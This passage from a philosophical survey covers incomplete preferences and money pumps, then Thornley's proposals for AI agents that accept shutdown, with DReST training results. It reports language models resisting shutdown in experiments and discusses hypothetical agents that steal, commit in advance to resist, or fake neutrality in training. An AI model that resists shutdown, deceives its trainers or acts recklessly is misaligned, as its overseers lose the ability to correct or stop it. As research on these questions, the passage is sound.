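John Broome has suggested that people should not repudiate their own decisions without a reason. When the woman takes the philosophy job, she decides in its favour. The second swap would repudiate that decision, and she has no reason to swap because she does not prefer law at $80,000 to philosophy. On this view, she can be at fault for making both swaps even if the second would be fine on its own.

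Chang replies that when two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them and thereby give herself a new reason in its favour. If the woman commits herself to philosophy, she may then have more reason to stay than to return to law at a lower salary. This protects her from a loss without any appeal to the salary she gave up, but someone who takes the philosophy job on a whim has no new reason to keep it.

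Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a rule that requires no commitment: an agent never takes an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. In the basic pump, the woman may keep law at $81,000 or swap it for philosophy. If she swaps, she has turned down law at $81,000, so she may not take law at $80,000, and she stays in philosophy.

The rule also deals with the four offers. If she refuses philosophy at $50,000, she may not later accept it at $49,000, so refusing the third offer can no longer hurt her. Likewise, if she refuses law at $80,000, she may not later accept it at $79,000. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to law at $81,000 or philosophy at $50,000. By her own preferences, neither is worse than law at $80,000 and one is better, so she has no reason to pay for safety.

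Thornley's rule would be a weak defence if it prevented losses by making her act against her preferences. He argues that it never does so, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose that the rule forbids her to take Y because she turned down something better, X, and that it leaves her only Z, although she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Y and Z are then both worse than X, which she could have had, so with foresight she would not have reached this point. If she did not know what offers were coming, she might still make a loss, but Thornley would blame her lack of information, not her preferences.

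Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001) had already shown that behaviour can be safe from money pumps even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions. Thornley adds a simple rule for preferential gaps.

Gustafsson objects that all such rules treat a sunk cost as a reason. When the woman considers the second swap, she has already given up law at $81,000 and cannot get it back by staying in philosophy. If she later regrets what she did, she should regret the first swap, because that is when she gave up something she preferred to what she ended with. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) takes the related view that people who stick to their plans escape exploitation, but that rationality does not require sticking to plans, because it applies to actions one at a time.

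The comparison with sunk costs is not quite fair. Someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket would do better, from that point on, to leave. The woman in the philosophy job has no preference between staying and moving, so she has to decide some other way, and letting her memory of what she gave up decide does her no harm. It is hard to see why this would be impermissible if she may toss a coin.

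That shows that she *may* follow Thornley's rule, but it is harder to show that she must. Suppose a second woman has the same philosophy job but was never offered law at $81,000. This second woman may move to law at $80,000, so a defender of a mandatory rule has to explain why the first may not, when both now face the same two options. But if the rule is optional, a person can ignore it and lose $1,000 a year through two choices that were each rational. Defenders of gaps then have to reject step 2 and say that only the sequence was irrational, much as Rabinowicz does.

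Thornley can leave that question open because his target is different from Gustafsson's. Some writers on AI safety have argued that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, since otherwise they would incur needless losses. That argument fails if an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the losses by following a rule that never conflicts with its preferences, whether or not rationality requires it to follow the rule.

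### Trammelling

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who have written about incomplete preferences in artificial agents, are not satisfied with this defence. They argue that preferential gaps lead agents to adopt strategies that are worse by the agents' own standards. They also worry that an agent that avoids such strategies will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, a process called *trammelling*.

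Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has turned down law at $81,000 will always choose philosophy over law at $80,000, as if it preferred philosophy. If it later turns down a philosophy job at $60,000, it will no longer take philosophy at $50,000 either. Each refusal can rule out some later choices, and after enough refusals an observer might see no sign of incomplete preferences in the agent's behaviour.

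In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen tries to answer both charges with a more general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent identifies the plans that are acceptable given its preferences, then rules out any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier stage. It may pick any plan that remains. Earlier stages matter only for choosing among acceptable plans, so the agent never has to choose something it disprefers. Petersen wrote in defence of Thornley's proposal for AI agents that accept being shut down, but the theorems apply to any agent with suitable preferences.

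Petersen makes a weaker assumption than full transitivity: the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it regards each option as at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. Under this assumption, the results depend on how the agent plans and what it knows.

- If there is no uncertainty, a money pump cannot force a loss on the agent, even if it never looks ahead.
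- If the agent looks ahead, picks a plan and reconsiders as it goes along, Dynamic Strong Maximality also keeps it from losses that its preferences merely permit. Under uncertainty, this result requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- If the agent predicts its own later choices by working backwards, the rule gives the same protection under uncertainty without that restriction.

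The last result is compatible with Gustafsson's argument, in which an agent works backwards and still loses, because the two agents treat ties differently. Gustafsson's agent guards against the worst thing it might later do, while Petersen's considers each way the tie could be resolved and picks the plan it likes best. Petersen's rule also uses earlier comparisons, which Decision-Tree Separability forbids. The theorems show that there is a consistent alternative to Gustafsson's principles, but anyone who accepts those principles will reject it.

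Petersen's answer to trammelling depends on whether the agent knows what choices it may face. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that trammelling does not occur if the agent does know, because an agent may be permitted to choose options that it does not choose. They imagine a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it does not follow that the mule prefers hay, since it could just as well have set off towards the water.

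This argument does not work if the agent meets options it had never considered, since it could not have included them in its original plan. For such cases, Petersen proves limits on trammelling. If no new options appear, the agent's preferences do not become more complete in practice. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far trammelling can go, and there will always be some sets of options for which gaps in the agent's preferences remain. These results assume that the sequence of choices involves no chance events. Petersen does not extend them to agents that face both chance events and unforeseen options, as most real agents do.

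A commenter on Petersen's article objected that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent settles at the start everything that it would otherwise have settled bit by bit. The objection has some force. Whenever Petersen's agent reaches an outcome under certainty, some complete ranking of the available outcomes would put that one at the top, so someone who watched a single run could not tell the agent from one with complete preferences. The two agents differ in what else they might have done, and this difference matters only if "preference" means more than a pattern in actual choices. The preference version of the small-improvement argument already uses the word in that broader sense.

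### Hare's gamble

Uncertainty raises a problem that an agent cannot solve by looking back at earlier options. In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a choice between two gambles that depend on the same coin toss. The toss determines which gamble gives the first of two options and which gives the second, and one of the gambles always adds a sweetening to whatever it gives. Francis and Gustafsson discuss the same kind of case. With law and philosophy as the two options, the choice could look like this.

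| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Law at $81,000 | Philosophy at $50,000 |
| Sweetened gamble | Philosophy at $51,000 | Law at $82,000 |

Suppose again that an extra $1,000 in either law or philosophy would not make the woman prefer that career to the other. Both gambles give her an even chance of each career, but the sweetened gamble pays $1,000 more whichever career she gets. A principle called *Stochastic Dominance* requires a person to prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes she prefers to the other's. It therefore requires the woman to prefer the sweetened gamble.

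*Statewise Maximality*, by contrast, permits her not to prefer the sweetened gamble, because she can be certain that it will not give her anything she prefers to what the plain gamble would have given her. If the coin lands heads, she will not prefer philosophy at $51,000 to law at $81,000. If it lands tails, she will not prefer law at $82,000 to philosophy at $50,000.

The usual defence of Statewise Maximality is that someone may defer to what she would think if she knew how the coin had landed. Francis and Gustafsson reply that people should not always defer in this way. Suppose that two gambles offer the same legal job. One pays $82,000 on heads and $81,000 on tails, and the other pays the reverse. She knows that she will not be indifferent between them once she sees the coin, but she should be indifferent now. Defenders of Statewise Maximality have to explain why she may defer about a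 lack of preference but not about a lack of indifference.

They also argue that she should look at the considerations behind her preferences. Fulfilment favours philosophy, but each gamble gives her philosophy half the time, so fulfilment does not favour either gamble. Pay favours the sweetened gamble, because it pays $32,000 more on tails, while the plain gamble pays only $30,000 more on heads. Taken together, the two considerations favour the sweetened gamble. This reasoning doesn't require her to say how much fulfilment a dollar is worth, so she can accept it and keep the gap in her preferences.

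Another of their examples shows that a person can reasonably prefer one gamble to another without preferring any outcome of the first to any outcome of the second. A job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with five days. Someone might not prefer the first package to either of the other two, because each of them is better in one respect. But the gamble offers $150,000 and 30 days on average, which is less of both, so she could sensibly prefer the job. This weakens the idea behind Statewise Maximality, that a preference between gambles must come from a preference between the outcomes a person might get.

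The disagreement also affects what counts as a loss. Suppose the woman chooses a job after the coin lands, instead of choosing between the two gambles directly. On heads, she chooses between law at $81,000 and philosophy at $51,000, and on tails, between philosophy at $50,000 and law at $82,000. Her preferences permit her to take law on heads and philosophy on tails, and that plan amounts to the plain gamble. Thornley's rule allows the plan, because either way she does not prefer the job she turns down to the one she takes. Petersen's agent would avoid it, because it compares whole plans at the start, and the opposite plan is better on every complete ranking that fits its preferences. If Stochastic Dominance is correct, she passes up a better gamble by following the plan, although neither choice would be a mistake on its own. If Statewise Maximality is correct, she loses nothing, since however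 the coin lands, she does not prefer the job she turned down to the one she has.

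## Preferential gaps in AI agents that accept shutdown

Thornley defends preferential gaps because he wants to build AI agents that have them. An agent with internet access could stop people from switching it off, for instance by copying itself to another server. Many goals would give it a reason to do so, because it can do little to achieve them once it is off. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

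### Why indifference is not enough

Thornley's case against complete preferences has two steps. The first is a theorem that an agent will act on any preference it has about the button. David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six conditions for the theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
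- It prefers gambles that give it a better chance of what it prefers.
- It does not mind how a gamble divides probability among outcomes it is indifferent between.
- It plans by working backwards from its own predicted choices.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it.

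The second step shows that a useful agent with complete preferences will often have one of these preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley frames the argument in terms of trajectories, which are complete courses of events up to the agent's shutdown. Let A be a short trajectory in which the agent earns its user $1, A+ an equally short one in which it earns $2, and B a long one. A useful agent prefers A+ to A. If it is indifferent between A and B, it prefers A+ to B, which can give it a reason to hasten its shutdown. If it is indifferent between A+ and B, it prefers B to A, which can give it a reason to prevent shutdown. It cannot be indifferent between B and each short trajectory, because transitivity would make it indifferent between A and A+, and it would have no reason to earn the second dollar. An agent indifferent in every such case would have no goals.

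Escaping this result requires giving up one of the conditions. One could train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts this would work reliably, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying its user. He also expects competent agents to have transitive preferences. He therefore gives up completeness, so that the agent can prefer A+ to A and still have no preference between B and either of them.

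This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, but Thornley's agent would have much wider gaps than the would-be lawyer. A large enough raise would make her prefer law, whereas the agent must lack a preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however much either is improved. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each.

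The design requires gaps in the agent's preferences but not in value itself. A short trajectory in which the agent cures a disease is plainly better than a long one in which it achieves nothing, yet the agent must lack a preference between them. Someone who agrees with Dorr and colleagues that good things are always comparable could still build such an agent.

### From trajectories to gambles

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes that agents satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

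POST alone would be a poor safeguard. If resisting shutdown certainly led to a long trajectory and allowing it certainly led to a short one, the agent would choose at random and sometimes resist. Thornley answers that a competent agent never faces such a choice, because it assigns some probability to both early and late shutdown whatever it does. It therefore chooses between gambles, and he gives the following argument that it will not choose to resist.

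1. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. (POST)
2. It also has no preference between two gambles that have no possible length in common. (From 1 and further conditions)
3. An agent that has no preference between several outcomes will not pay to make some of them more likely. (Assumption)
4. So it will not pay to make early or late shutdown more likely. (*Neutrality*, from 2 and 3)
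5. Resisting shutdown uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. (Assumption)
6. So the agent does not resist. (From 4 and 5)

"Paying" here means choosing a gamble that is worse given some trajectory length and no better given any other. Thornley supports step 3 with the example of a prize wheel in an ice-cream shop. If you have no preference among the flavours on the wheel, you will not bribe the server to bias the spin.

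Step 2 depends, among other further conditions, on *Negative Dominance*, the condition that an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Francis and Gustafsson's example of the $160,000 job is a counterexample, but it doesn't necessarily defeat the proposal, because Thornley thinks training could produce step 2 directly.

To see how the agent differs from an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, suppose that resisting shutdown reduces utility by one unit but raises the chance of late shutdown from 50% to 90%.

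| | Utility if shutdown is early | Utility if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | 4 | 9 | 90% | 8.5 |
| Do not resist | 5 | 10 | 50% | 7.5 |

The ordinary maximiser resists because resisting has the higher expected value (8.5 against 7.5). Thornley's agent does not resist, because resisting is worse whether shutdown is early (4 against 5) or late (9 against 10).

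Neutrality settles this case but leaves many ordinary ones unsettled. Suppose one action earns $1 today and nothing tomorrow, while another earns nothing today and $3 tomorrow. The first is better if shutdown comes tonight and the second is better if it comes later, so Neutrality does not favour either. To make the agent useful, Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up its expected utility given each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is, and chooses the option with the larger total. Here it chooses the second action, which totals 0 + 3 = 3, over the first, which totals 1 + 1 = 2.

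The derivation requires four things besides Neutrality. Among gambles of any single length, the agent must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness. Its indifference between some mixed gambles must determine how it weighs a gain at one length against a gain at another. Its preferences must be transitive. Finally, it must be indifferent to replacing part of a gamble with something it likes equally well, if the replacement does not change the probability of any length.

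Designers can choose the scale so that the agent acts as if early shutdown were unlikely, or as if it had any other fixed probability. The agent then behaves like a person who is certain that she cannot change her chance of dying at any given moment. She would still make long-term investments but would not pay for protection against death.

Step 5 has exceptions. An agent that wants paperclips might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Thornley proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down. A harder case arises when surviving would be evidence of the agent's own power. Suppose allowing shutdown yields one paperclip if shutdown is early and three if it is late, while resisting yields none if it is early but ten if it is late, because an agent that resists and survives is probably powerful enough to make ten. Resisting is then worse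 at the shorter length but better at the longer one, and if the two lengths count equally, Neutrality+ favours resisting by a total of ten paperclips to four. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist too feebly to succeed. That is plausible for this example, but it makes safety depend on what the agent infers from its survival.

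### Training agents to choose at random

To produce POST, Thornley proposes a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent repeats a task many times and earns less for a length it has already chosen often. On the *i*-th attempt, its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is its score, m is the best score possible at the length it chose, n is the number of times it has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times it would have chosen each length if it had spread its choices evenly.

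Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the short one on its first four attempts. On the fifth, a perfect score earns 0.81 at the short length and about 1.23 at the long one. The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate. It does best by choosing a length at random and then scoring as highly as it can at that length.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, reports the first test. The researchers trained simple agents without neural networks to collect coins in gridworlds, which are small maps divided into squares. The agents learned to be both neutral and useful. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models.

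Each of their gridworlds has coins of different values and a button that delays shutdown. The neutrality score measures how random the agent's choice of episode length is. With two possible lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The usefulness score is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The comparison agents received an ordinary reward for coins.

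On new gridworlds, ordinary agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0 for neutrality and 0.67 and 0.64 for usefulness. The DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms. Their higher usefulness is surprising, since the ordinary agents had done better on the training maps. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helped prevent overfitting.

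They also trained four language models on 2,048 prompts that offered better and worse work at two shutdown times. In one example, the model could deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3 after 50,000 timesteps, or one scoring 9 or 7 after 100,000. The models were meant to choose at random between the 5 and the 9. On new kinds of task, all four nearly always chose the better work for whichever time they picked, and they picked the time much more randomly than before training.

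A second test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when shutdown happened, a choice they had not faced in training. In one prompt, a legal summary would score 3 if shutdown was early and 9 if it was late, with a 35% chance of late shutdown. The model could raise that chance to 75% by writing a script, but the scores would fall to 1 and 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would write it and a neutral agent would not. A follow-up test used only cases where the expected gain was small. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the ordinary reward and the second is for DReST.

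| Model | Neutrality score | Paid to influence shutdown | Paid when the gain was small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

In every model, DReST lowered the share of answers in which the model accepted worse work to influence shutdown. More random choices do not fully explain this, because randomness would push the rates towards 50%, and two of the models fell below 50% when the gain was small. The DReST models also continued to influence shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved their work.

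Even so, all four models paid in most of their answers on the main test. They had learned to choose fairly randomly between fixed lengths, as POST requires, but not to follow Neutrality. Perhaps their lack of preference did not carry over to gambles, or perhaps they break step 3 and pay to shift probability between outcomes they do not rank. Either way, Thornley's proof does not yet apply to them.

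The results looked stronger before Cullen and colleagues revised them in October 2026. In the earlier version, DReST cut the share of prompts on which paying for influence was the most likely choice from 59% to 1% in one model and from 53% to 0% in another. They then found that the order of the options had partly driven some of the results, and reran the experiments with larger models that could reason before answering.

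It is not yet known whether the method would work on much more capable agents. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than human values, because the condition is simple and trainers can easily observe a trajectory's length and reward it accurately. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested that comparison. A capable agent might choose randomly in training just to earn the reward, while keeping a preference for long trajectories that it acts on later. Thornley argues that his method largely avoids such deception, but experiments on coin-collecting agents and small language models provide little evidence on whether it does.

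### Trammelling and commitments

Trammelling could make an agent resist shutdown again even if it had acquired POST. Thornley's rule against money pumps bars an agent that has passed up a short trajectory earning $10 from later accepting a short one that earns $5, so the agent will reliably choose a long trajectory instead and act as if it wanted to stay switched on.

Petersen's theorems limit this effect, and the move to gambles suggests a further reply. After training, the agent chooses only between gambles with the same possible trajectory lengths, and under Neutrality+ it has complete preferences over those gambles. It therefore has no preferential gaps between them for its earlier refusals to fill. During training, it chooses between trajectories of different lengths, but it cannot remember its earlier choices. This reply works only if the agent never becomes certain that an action rules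 out some length.

Neutrality+ has a different problem with plans. Suppose an agent earns $1 in each of two periods and then tosses a coin. After the bad result, it will run for a third period but earn nothing more. After the good result, it would earn $3 in the third period, but it will probably be shut down first. If it builds a robot beforehand to resist shutdown after the good result, its expected earnings given late shutdown rise from $2.50 to $3.33. Its expected earnings given early shutdown are $2 either way, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it is free. Nate Soares and colleagues described this problem, known as *managing the news*, in 2015.

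Thornley replies that the agent has to bind itself in advance, because once it has seen the coin it will not want to spend resources on resistance. Binding itself also uses resources, so if the robot costs $1, Neutrality+ rules out building it. When a commitment uses few enough resources to be worth making, the agent will choose the method that uses the least, and Thornley expects people to notice it.

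This reply fits badly with his answer to money pumps, which relies on the agent sticking to a plan. An agent that can stick to any plan does not need a robot, because it can plan to resist after the good result. Thornley could limit the agent to his original rule, which never makes it act against a preference. But neutral agents also violate the *independence* axiom, which requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble. Money pumps that exploit this violation involve later choices where the agent does have preferences, so his original rule would not stop them. He acknowledges that such pumps might lead an agent to change its own preferences, but expects this to be difficult, resource-intensive and usually visible.

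### Recklessness and lost performance

An agent that ignores how likely shutdown is will also ignore the risk of provoking it. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. On average, working brings the user $100 and stealing brings $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more whether shutdown is early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101).

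Thornley replies that any agent not fully aligned with human wishes will sometimes do things people dislike, that this one at least lets them shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to care about not stealing. These are good replies when the damage is limited, but retraining comes too late if the agent's first reckless act does irreversible harm, and the threat of shutdown would not deter the agent.

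The recklessness does not apply to every danger. Thornley defines length by when the agent receives a shutdown signal, so being hit by a car does not count as shutdown. A rubbish-collecting robot with an even chance of being wrecked if it crosses a busy road can still prefer to wait.

Thorstad thinks the loss of performance is a serious drawback. He describes a gridworld that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An agent trained with DReST presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

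Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect her car. Whether or not someone smashes her windscreen, she will wish she had not paid, but paying makes the damage much less likely. Thornley points out that she prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. The POST agent has no corresponding preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards, but its user prefers the extra money. The user probably loses less with an agent that keeps running until someone stops it than with one that must choose how long to run, but the theft example shows the loss can still be large.

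### Whether agents need gaps to accept shutdown

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows how hard it is to shut down an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An AI agent that receives an urgent request to shut down may likewise take it as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. If the agent also cares about respecting people's wishes, it will not be indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button after such a request, so the sixth condition of the theorem fails.

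Thornley intends POST as a backup for agents that have failed to learn what people want, and such an agent might understand the request and not care. Thorstad answers that an agent can be less than fully aligned and still care enough to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This criticism is fair against the theorem as an argument that AI threatens human existence, but weaker against POST as a precaution, which could be worth having even if agents that would ignore such a warning are unlikely.

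Experiments have given mixed evidence about whether telling a model to allow shutdown is enough. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs to finish a set of maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. But Schlatter's team found that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message.

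In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) instead propose making obedience an absolute priority. Their agent has *lexicographic* utilities, meaning that it first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers its task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. If the instruction is to keep running, the same priority favours staying on.

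Benavoli and colleagues also use incomplete preferences, but attribute them to the human. They prove that a person who must choose between options she finds incomparable may reverse her choice from one occasion to the next, and will therefore look irrational to an agent that assumes her preferences are complete. An agent that learns from her choices should allow for gaps in her preferences, whether or not it has any of its own.

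A lexicographic agent would avoid Thornley's problem with recklessness, because it could give full weight to how its actions affect its chances of continuing to run. But it would have to recognise every way of evading a shutdown instruction, the difficulty that led Thornley to look for a simpler condition. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would find it hard to learn from preference data that the value of shutting down depends on the instruction. Giving obedience strict priority could also make the agent useless under uncertainty, since it would sacrifice any amount of useful work to make disobeying even slightly less likely.
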